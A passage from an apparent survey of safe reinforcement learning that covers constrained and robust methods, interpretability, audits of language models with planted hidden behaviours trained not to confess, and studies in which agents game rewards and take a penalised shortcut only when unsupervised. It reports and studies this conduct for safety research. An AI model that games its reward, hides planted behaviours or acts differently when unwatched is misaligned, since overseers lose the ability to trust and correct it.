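The robot can take the short cut on 20 percent of trips and stay within the limit even if the fall rate is 0.10. On the other trips it tries the copy room, which might be worth 5. If the copy room is worth 2, repeated trips will bring its highest plausible value below 3, and the robot will go back to the hall. Its trips on the short cut also narrow the range of plausible fall rates. Once the highest plausible rate is 0.0625, the robot can use the short cut on 32 percent of trips, and the share approaches 40 percent if the true rate is 0.05.

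A robot that was also pessimistic about reward would never try the copy room. A robot that was optimistic about cost would take the shortcut every time and break vases at 2.5 times the permitted rate.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned this principle into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It starts with a policy known to be strictly within the limit and runs that policy until the data are good enough to certify others. In each later episode, it finds the policies whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. For an action that the robot has taken N times in a given state and at a given step, the pessimistic cost is

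estimated cost + (1 + HS) × √(Z/N)

where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode and Z is a logarithmic term. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every one of K episodes, while total regret grows only with the square root of K. The bound on regret is inversely proportional to the safe policy's distance from the limit, so a starting policy that is only just safe makes learning slow.

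This proof requires very large margins. With 20 states and 10 steps, the robot would have to repeat an action in the same state and at the same step more than 100 million times before the margin on its cost fell to 0.1.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) also assumes a safe starting policy, because the agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment, as in the example of the two identical buttons. When the learner knows only that a safe policy exists and what its safety cost is, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. But that total is net, so an episode well under the limit can cancel out one over it.

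Sometimes the limit itself is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) lets the learner estimate the limit from data and choose a cautious or a generous estimate. With the generous estimate, the learner can learn faster but commits some violations. The average violation per episode still shrinks towards zero.

### Caution that fades with experience

An earlier method tied the amount of caution directly to the amount of data. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, defined an ambiguity set over the agent's own actions, where robust planning usually has one over models of the world. In state s, the set contains every policy whose action probabilities are within a Kullback-Leibler divergence of ε(s) from the agent's, with

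ε(s) = C / n(s)^η

where n(s) counts visits to the state, and C and η are positive constants. The learner estimates values as if the worst policy in the set were choosing the actions. That policy multiplies the probability of each action by e^(−Q/λ), where Q is the action's estimated value, so bad actions become more likely.

Suppose the robot wipes the floor with probability 0.9, which is worth 10 points, and pokes a socket with probability 0.1, which is worth −50. The state's ordinary value is then 4. With C = 1 and η = 0.5, after 500 visits the worst policy pokes the socket about 20 percent of the time, and the state's value is −2. After 50,000 visits, the value is about 2.2. The robot therefore learns to avoid states where a slip would lose many points, but less strictly as its estimates improve.

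Smirnova and colleagues prove that their method converges on the best policy. In the proof, however, ε is zero in any state that has had less than an equal share of the visits, so the agent has no protection in the states it knows least about.

Distributionally robust soft actor-critic combines the method with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for varying its actions. On two simulated walking tasks, it reduced the standard deviation of the final policy's return by 76 and 78 percent, with no significant change in the average. The movements were also slower and less abrupt. These results show steadier behaviour, but the experiments had no separate cost and did not count harmful events. The method also guards only against errors from limited data, so the robot's caution will already have faded if someone waxes the corridor after 50,000 visits.

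### A limit that holds in every model

To cover the waxed corridor, designers can require the cost to stay within its limit under every model in an ambiguity set 𝒫. This gives the *robust constrained* problem:

maximise the minimum over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P), subject to the maximum over P in 𝒫 of J_C(π, P) ≤ d

The model with the lowest reward need not be the one with the highest cost. Suppose the short cut now has a swing door that may be stuck. If the door opens, the short cut earns 10 points and a vase falls on 5 percent of trips. If it is stuck, the robot takes a slower route that earns 4 points and passes no vases. Reward is therefore lowest when the door is stuck, while cost is highest when it opens. With the hall still worth 3 points and the limit still 0.02, the best policy takes the short cut on 40 percent of trips and is guaranteed 3.4 points on average.

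An algorithm can miss this if it subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each fallen vase and then looks for the single model that gives the lowest combined score. When λ is 0, that model is the one in which the door is stuck and nothing falls. The algorithm therefore counts no fallen vases, leaves λ at 0 and sends the robot down the short cut on every trip. If the door works, the robot breaks a vase on one trip in 20.

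Using a separate worst model for each quantity avoids this mistake but leaves another problem. In an ordinary constrained problem with a strictly safe policy, some penalty weight gives the penalised problem the same value as the constrained one. This property, called *strong duality*, is why primal-dual methods work, and it holds because mixing two policies also mixes their visits to each state. In the robust problem, the worst model changes with the policy, and Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that such a weight may not exist.

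The RNPG algorithm evaluates each cost under its own worst model and does not search for a Lagrange multiplier. If the robot is well over a limit, the next update reduces the largest excess. Otherwise, it improves the worst-case reward. To cut the remaining error tenfold, RNPG needs about 100 times as many updates, whereas the bound for an earlier method, EPIRC-PGS, implies about 10,000 times as many. RNPG's bound assumes the learner knows how far inside the limits the best policy lies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also uses separate worst models and does not require strong duality.

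Ganguly and colleagues tested RNPG on small problems. In one, a swimmer moves among six islands, and the water becomes more dangerous towards one bank. Of the methods compared, only RNPG found a policy within the limit. It took 49 seconds, while EPIRC-PGS took between 191 and 290. The proof assumes that the original model gives some probability to every outcome that any model in the set allows, so if nobody included the flooded office in the original model, it is missing from the whole set.

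Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a policy against an adversarial transition model that lowers reward minus weighted cost. In principle, such an adversary could miss a transition model that raises cost if that model also raises reward. They nevertheless report significant gains over standard policy optimisation in robustness tests.

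### When the simulator and the world differ

Robot engineers more often use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in copies of a simulator that differ in friction, weights and motor strengths. It is easy to run, but a policy can meet a safety limit on average across the copies and still exceed it in the copy that most resembles the real world.

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the difference. The real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

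γL/(1 − γ) × (average distance between simulated and real next states)

where L measures how sharply future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99L, so small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Nobody can measure the distance before the robot has entered the real world. SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among several simulators about where an action leads. It adds the variance of their predictions, times a constant, to the cost of each action, and then runs an ordinary algorithm for constrained problems. If simulators with different floors agree about where the cleaning robot will stop on carpet but not on wax, it learns to slow down before the wax.

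As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both. Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. On the car, it also earned less reward because it often overshot the target. On the Go1, RAMU, an earlier robust method run with its default settings, completed about 12 percent of trials without falling, while SPiDR completed all of them. The team ran only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

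The guarantee holds only if the simulators disagree strongly wherever they are wrong. Simulators that share an error will agree, as reward models in an ensemble can. One test of this weakness was a simulated racing task in which the training simulator left out some of the test simulator's physics. SPiDR was the only method that kept to the limit, but this result does not rule out shared errors on other tasks.

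*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared many robust algorithms under the same set of changes. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, SPiDR and domain randomisation scored equally well on the task, but SPiDR kept the arm's joints within the cost budget in 84 percent of episodes, while domain randomisation never did. One researcher worked on both SPiDR and *RobustRLlib*, so the comparison is not fully independent.

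Robust methods outperformed standard ones across the wider benchmark, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the strongest. Methods did not reliably do best under the type of change they were designed for. When several changes occurred together, even the best methods scored less than half as much as normal.

Some researchers add safeguards that operate while the system is in use. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that safety guarantees proved for fixed dynamics often fail when the dynamics change. It studies diabetes treatment, where responses vary between patients. A shield that predicts the effects of each action improved clinical safety measures without retraining the policy. *SAFTER* (2026) trains the policy together with its safety filter and reports strong performance under geometric changes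 in simulation and on real robots.

### Learning the constraint from people

In all of these methods, designers supply the cost function. A sensor can detect a fallen vase, but not rudeness or the loss of a cardboard model that somebody wanted. Designers have to learn such costs from people, and the learned costs can also be wrong.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) learned a safety constraint for language models from human judgements. Annotators judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful, and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The helpfulness judgements trained a reward model. The harmfulness judgements and safety labels trained a cost model, with the labels setting zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. An answer with cost C is predicted to be unsafe with probability 1/(1 + e^(−C)), which is about 88 percent for a cost of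 2. A primal-dual algorithm then maximised reward while keeping the average predicted cost under a limit.

"Safe RLHF" applied its method to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new judgements along the way. The share of harmful answers on its evaluation set fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. Using separate models for helpfulness and harm lets the penalty for harm adjust during training, so developers do not have to fix the trade-off between the two beforehand.

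However, the limit applies to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful.

A policy can also over-optimise a learned constraint. Suppose the 1,000 answers with the highest predicted reward are all harmful and the cost model rates 99 percent of them unsafe. A policy that maximises predicted reward among the answers rated safe will choose one of the ten that the cost model wrongly rates safe, so every answer it gives will be harmful. In the Road Runner experiment, the agent similarly found a way to die that the Blocker did not detect.

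The primal-dual method can make this worse. When the policy moves to harmful answers that the cost model rates as safe, the predicted cost falls, so the algorithm lowers the penalty for harm and gives reward more weight. New judgements of the policy's latest answers can correct the cost model if the annotators notice the harm.

*A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors* (2023) proposes three stages in which a robot explores safely, then aligns its idea of safety with people's, and finally collaborates with them. This order is awkward because the robot explores before it knows what people count as harm. The proposal partly addresses this by having the robot and people communicate throughout. The robot asks questions and explains its behaviour, perhaps hesitating visibly when unsure, and people can intervene or ask about its plans.

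It also lists reasons to distrust the answers. People may misstate what is dangerous, disagree with one another or mislead the robot on purpose. Earlier experiments suggest that people's feedback depends on what the robot currently does, so the same action may not always get the same judgement. This is a perspective article with no experiments of its own, and it describes the human labour needed for complex real-world tasks as prohibitive.

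### Asking for help

An agent can also hand over a decision when it is unsure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that keeps a set of its most probable world models and maximises its worst-case expected reward over them. Pessimism discourages this agent from exploring, so at any step it may defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. For example, if the mentor takes a short cut that a robot's pessimism would have led it to avoid, the robot still gets data about that route.

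Cohen and Hutter (2020) prove that a pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls towards zero. With enough pessimism, the agent is also very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers do not have to list such events, so this would cover even a flood that nobody had thought of. But the proof depends on an assumption about the class of models, which must include the true one, and no practical program could fully carry out the agent's calculations.

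*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs.

They first show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help in a constant fraction of rounds or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time, provided that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods and an answer for one situation is nearly right for similar ones. For example, if the number of questions equalled the square root of the number of rounds, a robot would ask 100 questions in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The agent still needs a mentor who answers in time, and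 low regret relative to a careless mentor is little evidence of safety.

These guarantees also require the agent to detect when a situation is unfamiliar. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this with CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They compared several rules for when to ask for help, and asking improved performance consistently. But under rules based on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further tests suggested that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, in which case the agent could not have detected that the coin was in a new place.

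## What interpretability shows about goals and safety

In the offices where the only mess was mud on the front mat, a robot that had learned to remove messes would act the same way as one that had learned to scrub the mat, so the designers could not distinguish them by testing there. They could do so in a new office, but only if somebody thought of one where the two goals lead to different actions. *Interpretability* research instead looks for evidence in what a trained network computes between its inputs and its actions.

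According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour alone can identify an agent's goal only if the observer sees everything relevant and can design environments to test the agent in, and the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. The paper describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so it looks for representations of the goal inside the network. Examining the network may also help to distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. For example, a robot meant to fetch coffee may go to the front door because its goal is to reach the doormat, or because its goal is to get coffee but it has a wrong belief about where the kitchen is.

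### What a CoinRun network detects

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that plays CoinRun, the game in which agents in later experiments ran past a coin that researchers had moved. Part of the network predicts the agent's chance of finishing the level. Hilton and colleagues used *attribution* to estimate how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers that prediction for a given picture. They grouped the layer's channels into a few components and found some that respond to coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

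This helped explain the agent's mistakes. The agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted into it. At another point, the predicted chance of success jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a yellowish shape beside a wall for a coin.

To check their interpretation, the researchers edited the network's weights to blind it to buzzsaws. Over 10,000 levels, failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, and other failures hardly changed. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.2 percent of levels. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed.

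The analysis does not show whether the agent is after the coin or the end of the level. The coin in this game is at the end of the level, so seeing it should raise the predicted chance of success in either case.

Hilton and colleagues also suspected that a network's features become readable only if its training was varied enough. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's features made sense. With more levels, the average rose from 20 to 84 percent, and the share of unseen levels completed rose from about 63 to 99 percent. The judgements were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Training that varies too little makes goal misgeneralization more likely, and if the hypothesis is right, it also makes the problem harder to detect because the network's features are harder to read.

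### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the top right region of the maze. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner separate at some square, so it hadn't simply learned to go to the corner.

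The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers called *activations*. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activations were high where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in that different maze, compared with 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

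The researchers could also steer the agent. Raising one activation out of 32,768 often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too. The researchers also recorded how activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting that change made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it made no difference.

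This is good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it, but weaker evidence that examining a network's internals can predict what the agent will do in a new situation. Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4 percent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, but they used three distances in the maze rather than anything inside the network. They also knew beforehand, from the agent's behaviour, that it sometimes pursued the wrong goal.

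### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a flaw that nobody had reported before. They built agents that work in steps a person can follow. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distance and speed, and passes these to a small network that chooses the action. The researchers then converted the network into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

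In Pong, a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed an agent choosing its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball. This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball is above 99 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable indicator of where the ball is.

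The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agents with trees fell to the level of random play, and so did ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. *Importance maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence a network's decision, had not revealed this weakness in the deep networks. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looks sensible, but they don't show how the network uses each object.

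Of these three studies of game agents, this one has the clearest successful prediction, because reading one kind of agent suggested a test that another, unreadable kind then failed. The researchers also found a simple repair. They removed the opponent from the list of objects, and new agents learned to play both versions of the game. The original agents may not have had a wrong *goal*, however. They may have been trying to return the ball all along and lost the only cue they had learned to use, in which case Shah and colleagues' definition might class the failure as one of capability.

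The method also needs a program that can list the objects. Delfosse and colleagues extracted them from the game's memory almost without error. When they simulated detection errors, a neural version of their agents still learned comparable policies in all but one of the games tested. The method would be harder to apply in an office, because somebody has to decide which objects and relations to list.

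### Auditing language models for hidden behaviours

Auditors of a language model have no list of objects to start from, and the model may give misleading answers about itself. Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. Marks and colleagues worked on such audits in 2025, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses several of their techniques in a much larger test.

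The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

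| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the auditor began, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

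The three best tools use only the target's text. Tools that read or change its activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The gain did not carry over to harder targets, where tools that had helped on easy ones often made the audit worse.

These figures measure a tool as used by one particular auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the auditor failed to use, because it rarely called the tool, could not separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same activations. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than objectives that develop during reinforcement learning. Some, like flattery, showed up in ordinary conversation and could be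 found without interpretability.

### Rebuilding the reward from the model's answers

If an auditor can sample answers from a model before and after RLHF, the difference between them is evidence about what the training rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this to reconstruct a reward function without seeing the original reward model. When RLHF maximises reward minus a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies

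π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before training, x is the prompt and y is the answer. Answers that became much more common must therefore have had high rewards. To estimate R, the method mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier one and trains a new network to pick out the trained model's answer. If that answer scores 2 and three others score 0, the network gives it a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 71 percent.

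Next, a *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations of a layer in the new network as a combination of a few features from a long list. The estimated reward is then a sum of contributions, one for each active feature, plus a constant. Beigi and colleagues need a small set of answers already known to be reward hacks. They flag a feature if it raises the estimated reward on those answers and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual average.

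For example, suppose apologies usually contribute 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, but contribute 1.4 on the hacked answers. That is four standard deviations above normal, so the method flags that feature. If helpfulness usually contributes 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 1.6 on the hacked answers, the method does not flag it. Developers can then retrain the model on the reward without the flagged features.

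Beigi and colleagues report that their reconstructed reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original reward in tests on three known kinds of reward hacking, including excessive length and needless refusals. Models trained on the reconstructed reward won about half of their comparisons with the original trained models. The method identified hacked outputs with more than 90 percent precision, and retraining reduced hacking while keeping capabilities within 3 percent of their previous level.

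Reconstructing the reward is ambiguous in the same way as inferring a vase's value from the route a cleaner takes. Beigi and colleagues accept this because they want a reward that explains the observed change in behaviour, even if it isn't the original one. The flagged features also belong to the new network, so they are not direct evidence of what the language model computes.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a language model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions, and trains a classifier to tell from the activations whether an answer is a hack while the model is still writing it. The method depends on existing examples of hacking, so it may miss a new kind of hack.

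### Policies small enough to check

Designers can also avoid the problem of reading a large network by replacing it with something simpler. VIPER, the algorithm in Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama's *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), trains a decision tree to imitate a network. The current tree plays the game, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the algorithm fits a new tree to all the examples so far. It gives each state a weight equal to

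V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the network's expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first. The weight is large where the worst action would be disastrous. A cleaning robot's tree would therefore learn to imitate the network closely beside the vase and less closely in an empty corridor.

Mathematical software can check every path through such a tree. The trees played as well as the networks they imitated, but the researchers verified only modest properties.

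| Task | Nodes in the tree | What the check established | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | How far each of 5 random states can change before the action changes | Nothing about how the game works |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall for an opponent | 31 | The paddle never misses, after a repair | Exact, frictionless motion and a minimum vertical speed |
| Moving a cart with a pole on it | 3 | The pole stays up for ten steps | A linear approximation of the motion |
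| Balancing the pole in place | 3 | The pole settles upright from a small range of starting positions | A more accurate approximation |

The simplified Pong result shows that a proof can rule out failures that testing misses. The tree had a perfect score over 50 games, but the software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by adding one question to the tree, and the software then proved that no losing positions remained. The original network didn't fail from that position, but they couldn't tell whether it failed from others.

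In Atari Pong, the tree's inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle, so it could not have followed the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' agents later did. The proof did not rule out this flaw, because it covered only small changes around five states.

A tree that software can check may still be too large for a person to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through the deep trees VIPER grows. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that those trees also miss the best possible trade-off between size and performance. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the network.

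### Explaining why a shield blocks an action

A shield that blocks unsafe actions comes with a guarantee, but it is usually a huge table that doesn't show why an action is blocked. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain the shield and leave the learned policy as it is. They use a model of the environment and a safety rule to compute each action's risk, which is the probability that the agent will break the rule if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can.

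A decision tree sorts states by this risk. A state is safe if every action's risk is below the limit, critical if only some are, and dangerous if none is. If the agent has already broken the rule, the state is unsafe. In critical and dangerous states, another tree shows which actions the shield allows. If a user asks about a blocked action, the program lists the most likely ways that action could end badly. For example, the shield stops a car at position 3 from keeping its speed when there is an obstacle at position 7, because the car would reach position 5 and then hit the obstacle even if it braked.

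For a simulated three-lane motorway where the car can change speed, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes, while the layered version had a top tree of 57 nodes and lower trees averaging about 45. On a simpler motorway, a single tree needed only 18 nodes, so layering gained almost nothing. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for later.

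These trees reproduce the shield's classification exactly, whereas the importance maps were not faithful to the Pong networks. But the trees explain only why an action is dangerous. They would not reveal the problem with a robot that avoids every vase on its way to scrub a mat that is already clean.

### Explanations under distribution shift

A proof or explanation can stop applying when conditions change even slightly. Bastani and colleagues found that they could also repair the simplified Pong player by lengthening its paddle from 8 units to 9. The same tree, which can lose with the shorter paddle, then provably never loses. In one of Rieder and colleagues' tests, an agent crosses ice with a 5 percent chance of slipping at each step, and the shield blocks actions with a modelled risk above 7.5 percent. If the real ice is twice as slippery, an action with a modelled risk of 5 percent could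 have a real risk of about 10 percent, but the shield would still allow it and the explanation would still describe it as safe.

Explanations of neural networks may also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because researchers usually develop them on familiar ones. The importance maps in Pong looked right as long as the opponent was visible. The buzzsaw detector that Hilton and colleagues found accounted for only part of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws, and a backup mechanism could take over when the inputs change. Researchers can guard against this by using an explanation to predict what the agent will do in an unfamiliar situation, then testing the prediction, as Delfosse and colleagues did when they hid the opponent.

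There is little evidence so far that using interpretability to read a model's goal has prevented harm. The two Pong repairs come closest, but the worst that could have happened in either case was a lost game. *AuditBench* measures whether auditors find a planted behaviour, not whether anyone can then remove it. Beigi and colleagues reduced reward hacking, but only after someone had recognised examples of it from the model's answers.

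## Reward hacking and exploration in language model agents

Most of the agents described so far began training by acting more or less at random, but a language model starts out knowing a great deal about how tasks usually go. A model told to clean an office would not need thousands of trials to discover that covering a camera hides a mess. It explores by writing out plans, most of which look sensible, and trying them. It therefore makes fewer blunders like the one with the wet mop, but it may also find a loophole in the reward on its first attempt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that such models can reason about how developers evaluate them.

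Many language model agents can run commands, edit files and use the internet, so an agent that tries a bad action during training or testing can delete a real file.

### A score the agent cannot see

Leike and colleagues built the AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017 as a set of minimal safety checks. Each environment is a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. An environment tests robustness if the two rewards are identical and specification if they differ. Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to earn the observed reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden one in the specification problems. Leike and colleagues accept that it can seem unfair to judge an agent by a score it never sees, but they expect real designers to also leave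 some of what they want out of the observed reward.

In the Boat Race environment, the agent moves around a circuit of eight cells, four of which have arrows. It earns 3 points for entering an arrow cell clockwise and loses 1 point per move. The hidden reward adds 1 for each clockwise move and subtracts 1 for each counterclockwise move. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves, and stepping on and off a single arrow cell earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves. Both average half a point per move.

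In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a tile with a penalty of 30 points. The hidden reward always includes the penalty, but the observed reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half of the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The rules imply the following averages, with 50 moves in Boat Race:

| Environment | Behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
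|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | Completes laps | 25 | 50 |
| Boat Race | Steps on and off one arrow | 25 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | Always takes the detour | 41 | 41 |
| Absent Supervisor | Always takes the shortcut | 32 | 17 |
| Absent Supervisor | Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |

### Four models without training

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the grids into text and gave them to four language models. The prompt named the agent's symbol and the four possible moves, but did not mention an objective, a reward or any danger. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 moves in each environment, over five random seeds. The table gives observed reward first and hidden reward second. In Distributional Shift, which moves the lava between training and testing, the two rewards are the same.

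| Model | Absent Supervisor | Boat Race | Distributional Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.8 / 0.4 | −19.0 / −14.0 | −34.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.1 / 13.4 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.5 / 5.4 | −19.9 / −9.1 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.8 / 12.3 | 24.1 / 48.4 | −6.5 |

All four models took the shortcut in Absent Supervisor whether or not the supervisor was present. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly, while GPT-5-mini got stuck moving back and forth between two cells, even though it described this in its reasoning. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps.

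Çağatan and Zhao call these failures specification gaming, but a model given no information about the reward may just be heading for the cell marked G. High scores can also be misleading. In another environment, which tests whether an agent will disable its own off switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

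### Training on the observed reward

The stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning on four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The algorithm, GRPO, sampled four attempts from the same starting point and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom in every environment.

In Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, the rewards an agent gets by repeatedly stepping on and off one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three 7B runs reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the third stalled. The 14B model reached about 40 observed and 25 hidden. An agent that always takes the shortcut averages an observed reward of at most 32, so the 14B model must often have avoided the shortcut when supervised and taken it when not. Leike and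 colleagues designed the environment to detect this behavior. The gap between the two rewards is 15 points at both model sizes by Çağatan and Zhao's rounded figures, although they write that it narrows at 14B.

Training raised the hidden reward, since the untrained models could barely play. The 14B model's hidden reward in Boat Race began at about −29. But training did not close the gap between the rewards, and it opened one where the untrained models had no comparable gap.

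Models did much better in Distributional Shift, where all sizes learned to avoid the lava and validation scores stayed close to training scores. In Island Navigation, which also has a correct reward, models up to 7B mistook water for the goal. Falling in ends the episode, and a short episode loses fewer points than a long, aimless one, so they learned to enter the water quickly. One 14B run learned to reach the goal, but this result did not hold across seeds.

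Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to exploration. They argue that a model competent enough to find a nearby reward settles on it before discovering anything safer. They tried several remedies:

- A prompt that encouraged the model to visit unfamiliar cells delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two made no difference.
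- GiGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, changed neither Absent Supervisor nor Island Navigation.
- A small entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

Poor exploration is a good explanation for failure in Island Navigation, where a model that reached the goal would have earned far more reward than one that drowned. It does not explain failure well in the two specification problems, Boat Race and Absent Supervisor. A model that tried every route in Boat Race would find that laps earn no more than stepping back and forth. In Absent Supervisor, it would find that the shortcut earns the most reward when the supervisor is absent, and better exploration could even teach it sooner to tell whether the supervisor is present. Because the objective is at fault in both problems, it is not surprising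 that remedies for exploration did not fix them.

The grids are tiny, and the larger models had three runs at most. The 14B runs in Boat Race and Absent Supervisor also stopped before fully converging. Çağatan and Zhao leave it to later work to show that the same thing happens with agents that write code or use tools.

### Exploits that come with the training data

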